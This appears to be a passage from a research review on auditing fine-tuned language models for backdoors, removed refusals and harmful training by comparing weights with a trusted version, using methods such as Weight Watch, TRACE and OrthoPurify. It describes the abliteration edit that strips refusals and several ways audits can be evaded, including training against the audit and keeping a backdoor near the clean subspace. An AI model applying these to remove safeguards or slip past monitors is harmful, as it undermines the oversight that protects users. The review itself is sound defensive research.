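Benchmarks test whether similarity measures track behaviour across many networks. In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network does and ignore changes that don't. They compared CCA, CKA and orthogonal Procrustes, an older method that rotates one set of activations onto another as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Every measure had weaknesses, but Procrustes did surprisingly well. In 2024, Klabunde and colleagues introduced ReSi, a larger benchmark that covers language, vision and graph networks, and found that no measure was best across all its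 tests. Both benchmarks compare activations rather than weight updates, and neither tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a good result on them is not enough to justify using a measure in a safety audit.

### How well each comparison predicted behaviour

The table also includes the test by Peleg and colleagues of geometric measures on unlearned models.

| Quantity compared | Behaviour | Strength of the link | Where it failed or remains uncertain |
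|---|---|---|---|
| Drift score from LoRA updates (Paul) | Compliance with harmful requests | Correlation of 0.72 across 24 adapters | Group membership could explain it; steered adapters scored lower than DPO adapters |
| Size of the LoRA update (Paul) | Compliance with harmful requests | Correlation of about 0.99 across eight adapters with one objective | Only 0.37 for inverted helpfulness; size did not identify the objective |
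| Cosine between refusal directions (Du and colleagues) | Compliance with harmful requests | A penalty reduced both drift and ASR in three models | A reversal counts as no drift; the direction can move to another layer |
| Angles between refusal subspaces (Asif and Amiri) | Compliance with harmful requests | Drift and ASR rose together during training | Longer training could explain both |
| Changes along the strongest pretrained directions (*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*) | Abilities outside mathematics | A penalty gained 0.1 to 1.6 points | No repeated runs; Dynamic Fine-Tuning kept more in Qwen2.5 3B despite greater activation drift |
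| CKA in the final layer (*One Model to Translate Them All?*) | Translation ability kept after merging | Correlation of 0.98 across eight tasks | The original model's BLEU score predicted it almost as well |
| PCA similarity, PCA shift and CKA (Peleg and colleagues) | Success of attacks on unlearned models | Correlation of 0.34 to 0.43 for the best measure | Weak for all four kinds of attack |

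## Trials of subspace comparison as an audit between model versions

An audit between model versions compares a model the auditor trusts with a later version of it. The aim is to flag harmful changes with few resources, ideally before anyone uses the new version. The detection rate is the share of harmful versions the audit flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless versions it flags. AUROC summarises both rates over all possible thresholds, but an auditor has to pick one threshold and accept the resulting errors.

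### Singular directions as alarms

Zhong and Raghunathan designed Weight Watch (2025) to monitor a fine-tuned model while people use it. The method flags unusual inputs rather than evaluating the model as a whole.

1. Compute the weight updates of the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 such directions.
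2. Run ordinary conversations through the model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine with any token's activation.
3. Flag any later input that falls outside the recorded range along any direction, then widen the range to include it.

After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low along a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, about 256,000 inputs would guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1%.

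The table shows how often Weight Watch flagged inputs that used a backdoor or asked about unlearned material.

| Model | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors added with LoRA (5 models) | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoors added with full fine-tuning (45 models) | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors added by poisoning RLHF (5 models) | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Harry Potter unlearned | 91% | 1.8% |
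| Hazardous biology and hacking unlearned with RMU | 36% | 0.7% |
| Harmful content unlearned with circuit breakers | 95% | 0.9% |

The paper summarises the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the weakest LoRA model. That model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges probably already covered them. Detection was much better with other trigger words.

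The directions seem to matter more than the amount of change. On the five models with poisoned RLHF, a monitor that measured only the size of the activation difference between the two versions caught between 12% and 97% of the attacks, at a false-alarm rate of 2%. Removing the flagged directions from the activations restored 77% of the RMU model's original performance on hazardous biology, which fits the evidence that unlearning often displaces knowledge instead of erasing it. The same method did not work on the Harry Potter model.

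Weight Watch can only detect a trigger when somebody uses it. For an audit before release, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million transcripts through three open models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the most extreme ones for each direction. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions related to emoji, while the other two models had one or two each. Qwen also used emoji in 50% of suitable answers, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two. But none of OLMo 7B's directions reflected political content, which made up about 2–4% of its sampled fine-tuning data. A subject can therefore be in the training data without having a matching direction.

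### Detecting removed refusals

Abliteration removes a model's refusals by editing its weights directly. If r is the refusal direction, with length 1, the edit subtracts everything that a matrix W writes along r:

ΔW = −r(rᵀW)

This update has one output direction and one input direction, so all its energy is in its strongest singular direction. Ordinary fine-tuning usually spreads its energy across more directions.

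*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* uses the strongest direction's share of the energy as one of two signals. The share doesn't depend on sign, so an edit that strengthened refusals along the refusal direction r would look the same as one that removed them. The second signal is the distance along r between a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the same distance in the starting model. It is near 1 if refusals are intact and falls towards 0 if they are gone. Measuring it requires prompts, which both models should receive in the same chat template.

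On 57 abliterated models and 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges, the energy share had an AUROC of 0.90 and the activation signal 0.84. Their standardised sum had an AUROC of 0.95. With a threshold calibrated on other model families, the audit flagged 90% of the abliterated models and 11% of the harmless ones. The harmless set contained no models trained to refuse more often, whose energy share could easily make them look abliterated. The audit depends on the right starting model, because both signals can look normal if an uploader names an already altered one. An owner can also evade the audit by training the model against it.

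### Signed comparison with reference updates

Bao and colleagues built TRACE (October 2026) on signed inner products. The auditor fine-tunes copies of the trusted model for three objectives: complying with harmful requests, refusing them, and doing ordinary tasks. Let μ_C be the average update for compliance, and let μ_N be the midpoint between the average updates for refusal and for ordinary tasks. TRACE approximates the unknown update as a mixture of the two:

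ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

It chooses the coefficients by least squares and doesn't allow negative values. The score is

γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

For example, let μ_C = (3, 1) and μ_N = (1, 3). The update (2.5, 1.5) equals 0.75μ_C + 0.25μ_N, so its score is 0.75. Doubling the update doubles both coefficients and leaves the score unchanged. Reversing the update makes both coefficients and the score 0. TRACE therefore depends on the update's sign but not its overall size. It needs no SVD or choice of k.

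The most important test used matched pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same prompts in the same order, with the same harmless examples and random seed, but one learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. TRACE distinguished the two kinds of model with an AUROC of 0.988.

| Method | Matched pairs | Same data as the references | Different harmful dataset | Newly written data |
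|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.988 | 0.911 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Size of the update | 0.744 | 0.709 | 0.643 | 0.704 |
| Singular-value statistics | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.632 | 0.664 |
| Subspace overlap | 0.566 | 0.586 | 0.613 | 0.661 |
| Activation changes on 30 prompts | 0.661 | 0.676 | 0.734 | 0.727 |

The subspace method in the table adapts Weight Watch. It uses the same references and scoring formula as TRACE but replaces the signed inner product with subspace overlap. LoRA complicates using this comparison to test whether sign matters. Bao and colleagues compared all eight input directions of each rank-8 update, and with LoRA these directions usually depend more on the random seed than on training. The two models in a matched pair shared a seed, so their input subspaces would be almost identical whatever they had learned. Comparing output directions would be a fairer test.

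Surprisingly, TRACE did worst on the same kind of data that the references used, probably because so few of the training examples were harmful. Each model trained on 100 examples, so a 1% share meant only one harmful example.

| Share of harmful examples | Against harmless training | Against matched refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 |
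| 10% or more | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The tests with different and newly written data started at 5%, where detection is already almost perfect. The average AUROC against harmless training at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 25% is 0.911, the same as the result on familiar data. The perfect scores on other data therefore don't mean that TRACE works better on unfamiliar data.

The score also correlated with attack success rate across 300 checkpoints, at 0.93 for Llama, 0.89 for Qwen, 0.85 for OLMo and 0.72 for Mistral. Much of this correlation reflects the difference between objectives, since models trained to comply have both higher scores and higher attack success rates. After Bao and colleagues controlled for the objective and the stage of training, the correlations were 0.52, 0.31, 0.30 and −0.18. The score is therefore better at identifying what kind of training a model received than at predicting how harmful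 it became.

TRACE needs few references. For Llama and Mistral, four per objective gave nearly the same results as 16, and eight were enough for Qwen and OLMo. The references also worked for much larger training runs. On models trained on 10,000 mixed examples, up to 10% of them harmful, the score's correlation with the harmful share was 0.98 for Llama and 0.99 for Qwen.

References trained with LoRA could rank fully fine-tuned models, and fully fine-tuned references could rank LoRA models, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. But in three of the four models, the LoRA and full fine-tuning directions from harmless to harmful updates had a cosine of less than 0.01, so the ranking must depend on a very small shared component.

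Choosing a threshold is harder than ranking models because changes to the learning rate and other settings shifted the scores as a whole but barely changed their order. An auditor who doesn't know the settings could therefore set the threshold too high or too low, and an AUROC calculated among models with the same settings wouldn't reveal this. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how TRACE would handle RL or several methods in sequence.

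### An unfamiliar backdoor

TRACE failed on a type of change that its references didn't cover. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers when a prompt contained a nonsense word. In their validation runs, the backdoor worked at least 99.7% of the time, and the models almost never gave toxic answers without the trigger. TRACE's AUROC was 0.232, worse than guessing, because the backdoored models usually looked safer than the clean ones. When a quarter or more of the training examples were poisoned, every backdoored model scored lower than every clean one. Paul's classifier had a similar problem with adapters made by a method that wasn't in its training data.

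The scoring formula may explain the result, because the score doesn't indicate when an update matches neither reference. Suppose μ_C and μ_N are (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), and the update is (0.1, 0.3, 10). The best fit is 0.1 times the harmless reference, so the score is 0, but this fit accounts for only 0.1% of the update's energy. If TRACE also reported the unexplained share, an auditor could treat such a model as unknown instead of safe.

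Adding 24 backdoored references for each model raised the AUROC to 0.721, with individual models ranging from 0.563 for OLMo to 0.990 for Qwen. With eight instead of 24, it was about 0.35. The added references came from the same poisoned dataset as the test models, so this result doesn't show that TRACE could find a different backdoor. They also slightly lowered the AUROC for the original task on familiar data, from 0.911 to 0.875.

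### Weight arithmetic

A simpler signed reference needs only two training runs. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on answers that show a trait, such as malice, and another on answers that show its opposite. They subtract the second copy's weight changes from the first's. Whatever both copies learned, such as the format of the answers, should largely cancel. Adding the difference to the model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

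For monitoring, the auditor computes the cosine between this difference and a new update. In tests on emergent misalignment, the cosine usually distinguished training on the harmful datasets from training on control data. However, the auditor can't tell from a single cosine what changed, and needs to compare it with the cosine for harmless training. In Nadaf's experiment, the first training step on ordinary conversation pointed more towards misalignment than the first step on insecure code.

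### Principal angles against a clean reference

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (October 2026) uses principal angles to find backdoors in models that describe images. The defender has the original weights, a suspicious fine-tuned version and 64 clean examples. The method, called OrthoPurify, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the original model on the clean examples for eight steps.
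2. Compute the principal angles between the ten strongest input directions of this clean update and those of the suspicious update.
3. Remove every direction of the suspicious update that is more than 50° from the clean subspace.

A few training steps are enough because the main directions of an update settle early. The suspicious directions found after two steps had a cosine above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model.

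OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. A control removed the same number of directions, chosen either at random from the ten strongest or for being closest to the clean subspace. The table shows attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on image descriptions.

| Attack | Before | Far from clean subspace removed | Random removed (average) | Closest removed |
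|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNet) | 99% | 0% | 71% | 84% |
| Faint overlay (Blended) | 98% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
| Slight distortion (WaNet) | 99% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Invisible code (ISSBA) | 98% | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| Patch, with the attacker's phrase inside a description (TrojVLM) | 100% | 0% | 60% | 93% |
| As above, with extra training losses (VLOOD) | 82% | 0% | 43% | 4% |

This is stronger evidence than most subspace studies offer, because the random directions came from the update's own main subspace. Removing the closest directions also stopped some attacks, but it damaged the image descriptions. Ignoring sign is fine here because the question is whether clean training uses a direction at all.

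OrthoPurify repairs models rather than flagging them. Applying it to clean models left their performance about the same. Using it as an audit would require knowing how often harmless fine-tuning also produces a direction beyond 50°. This could be common. With five directions per subspace, only one stood out in each attack, but with ten, the method removed between three and seven. Some of these were probably weak directions that would differ between any two training runs.

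An attacker can also train the backdoor to stay closer to the clean subspace. In a test of this attack, the defenders lowered the threshold to 20° and still removed the backdoor. A lower threshold would also flag more of the harmless directions.

### Language models as readers of weight changes

An auditor can't tell from a score what a model learned. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether a language model could work this out from a one-page summary of the weight change. The backdoored models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. When a prompt contained a secret phrase, they wrote code that sent web requests to a different address, such as one ending in "invalid" instead of "test".

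A script writes the page without running any text through either model. The first table lists the words closest to the strongest output directions of the weight updates. It ignores sign, so it can show that training affected a word but not whether the word became more likely. The second table keeps the sign and shows which words the last layer's MLP now favours at each word of some example answers.

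The singular directions alone would have missed many backdoors. They showed both the old and the new address ending in only 10 of 17 backdoored models. In three models from the development stage, the 16 strongest directions of a typical MLP update held only 15% to 19% of its energy.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read each page with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. For comparison, Bulut tried a simple script that looks for unexpected words in web addresses. In another test, GPT-6 Astra read a list of changes in the model's word probabilities on six ordinary coding tasks.

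| Reader and evidence | Backdoored, full fine-tuning | Clean, full fine-tuning | Backdoored, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, weight page | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Simple script, weight page | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, changes in word probabilities | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 |

GPT-6 Astra correctly described the change in all 40 cases it flagged from the weights. It flagged none when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the new address, and one when the description presented the new address as intentional. Its ability to take the purpose of the training into account is an advantage over a fixed score.

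However, running the models worked at least as well and didn't require the secret phrase. The difference was not statistically significant for full fine-tuning, but it was large for LoRA. The LoRA adapters changed only attention matrices, so the second table on the weight page was empty. The page was also designed with this type of backdoor in mind. GPT-6 Astra missed all 12 models that changed one character of the address, and found only 2 of the 16 with harmful changes that another language model had proposed.

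Auditing a model by reading its raw weights is harder. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, which couldn't run code, the weights of two small language models as plain text and told it that one was poisoned. It identified the poisoned model in all ten trials when the poison had been present throughout training, but in only seven of ten when later fine-tuning had added it, which could be luck. It told a malicious adapter from a harmless one in 23 of 32 trials. It did no better than chance on adapters with a backdoor, and it never found a trigger.

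Choosing between two models is also easier than judging one. In an earlier pilot by Bulut, a language model that could analyse the weights with code identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs. When given one model at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models.

### What the comparison costs

We can measure the computation in an audit by the number of tokens the audited model could process with the same number of operations. A model with 8 billion weights uses about 16 billion operations per token, because it multiplies and adds once for each weight. A full SVD of a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at least n, takes roughly 6mn² + 20n³ operations. Llama 3.1 8B has seven large matrices in each of its 32 layers. Decomposing them all takes about 390 trillion operations, as many as the model uses to process about 24,000 tokens.

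An approximate method that finds only the 20 strongest directions would take about as much compute as processing a few hundred tokens. The signed inner product of two updates takes about as much as processing a single token, so loading the files takes longer than the calculation.

Training the TRACE references can take around a thousand times as much compute as the full SVD. Each reference trains for 100 steps on 16 examples of up to 512 tokens, or about 820,000 tokens at most. LoRA training takes roughly twice as much arithmetic per token as running the model, so four references for each of the three objectives take as much compute as running the model on up to 20 million tokens, and eight take as much as up to 40 million.

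The same references can be used for every fine-tuned version of one starting model, but a new starting model needs new references. For the more than 3,000 versions of Llama-2 7B that Zhong and Raghunathan counted, 24 references would take about 13,000 tokens per version.

Testing behaviour also takes little compute. Generating 300-token answers to 500 harmful requests takes 150,000 tokens, plus grading. Bulut's comparison of word probabilities needed only 12 passes over short coding tasks, which probably takes less compute than a full SVD. The main reason to compare weights is therefore that it may reveal behaviour nobody thought to test.

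### False alarms when harmful versions are rare

Even a fairly accurate audit produces mostly false alarms if few models are harmful. If a host checks 10,000 models, of which 1% are harmful, an audit with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would on average flag 95 harmful models and 495 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
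| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1%.

At the same 1% share of harmful models, about 8% of the abliteration audit's flags on unfamiliar model families would be correct, based on its published rates. For GPT-6 Astra reading Bulut's weight pages, the figure would be 28%. Both figures assume that real models resemble the ones in the tests.

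Showing at 95% confidence that an audit's false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models, even if the audit raises no false alarms on them. The abliteration study used 37 clean models, so even with no false alarms, the true rate could be nearly 8%. TRACE's results for small shares of harmful data are based on ten clean checkpoints per model, so one false alarm would mean a measured rate of 10%.

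An audit with many false alarms can still help decide which models to test further. In the example, the host could run thorough behavioural tests on 590 models instead of 10,000 and still examine 95 of the 100 harmful ones. A flag alone would not justify removing a model, and the 9,410 unflagged models could not be assumed safe.

### Who can run the comparison

Platforms that host open models have the files of both versions, but they often rely on the uploader to say which came first. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* recommends that publishers sign their original checkpoints so that hosts can verify the starting point. Anyone who downloads both files can run the same comparison.

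The companies that train private models are in the best position to run this audit, because they have every intermediate checkpoint and know how each one was trained. They could compare the model before and after each training stage, which would make it easier to trace a change to a particular stage. But a comparison only finds what changed between two versions, so it misses a backdoor that was already in the trusted one.

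The outside assessors whom Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in autumn 2026 can compare versions of a private model only if their agreements cover the weights of both versions, or if the company runs the comparison for them. With TRACE, the company could keep the weights private by training references to the assessors' specification and reporting only the inner products, but the assessors would have to trust that it used the right checkpoints.
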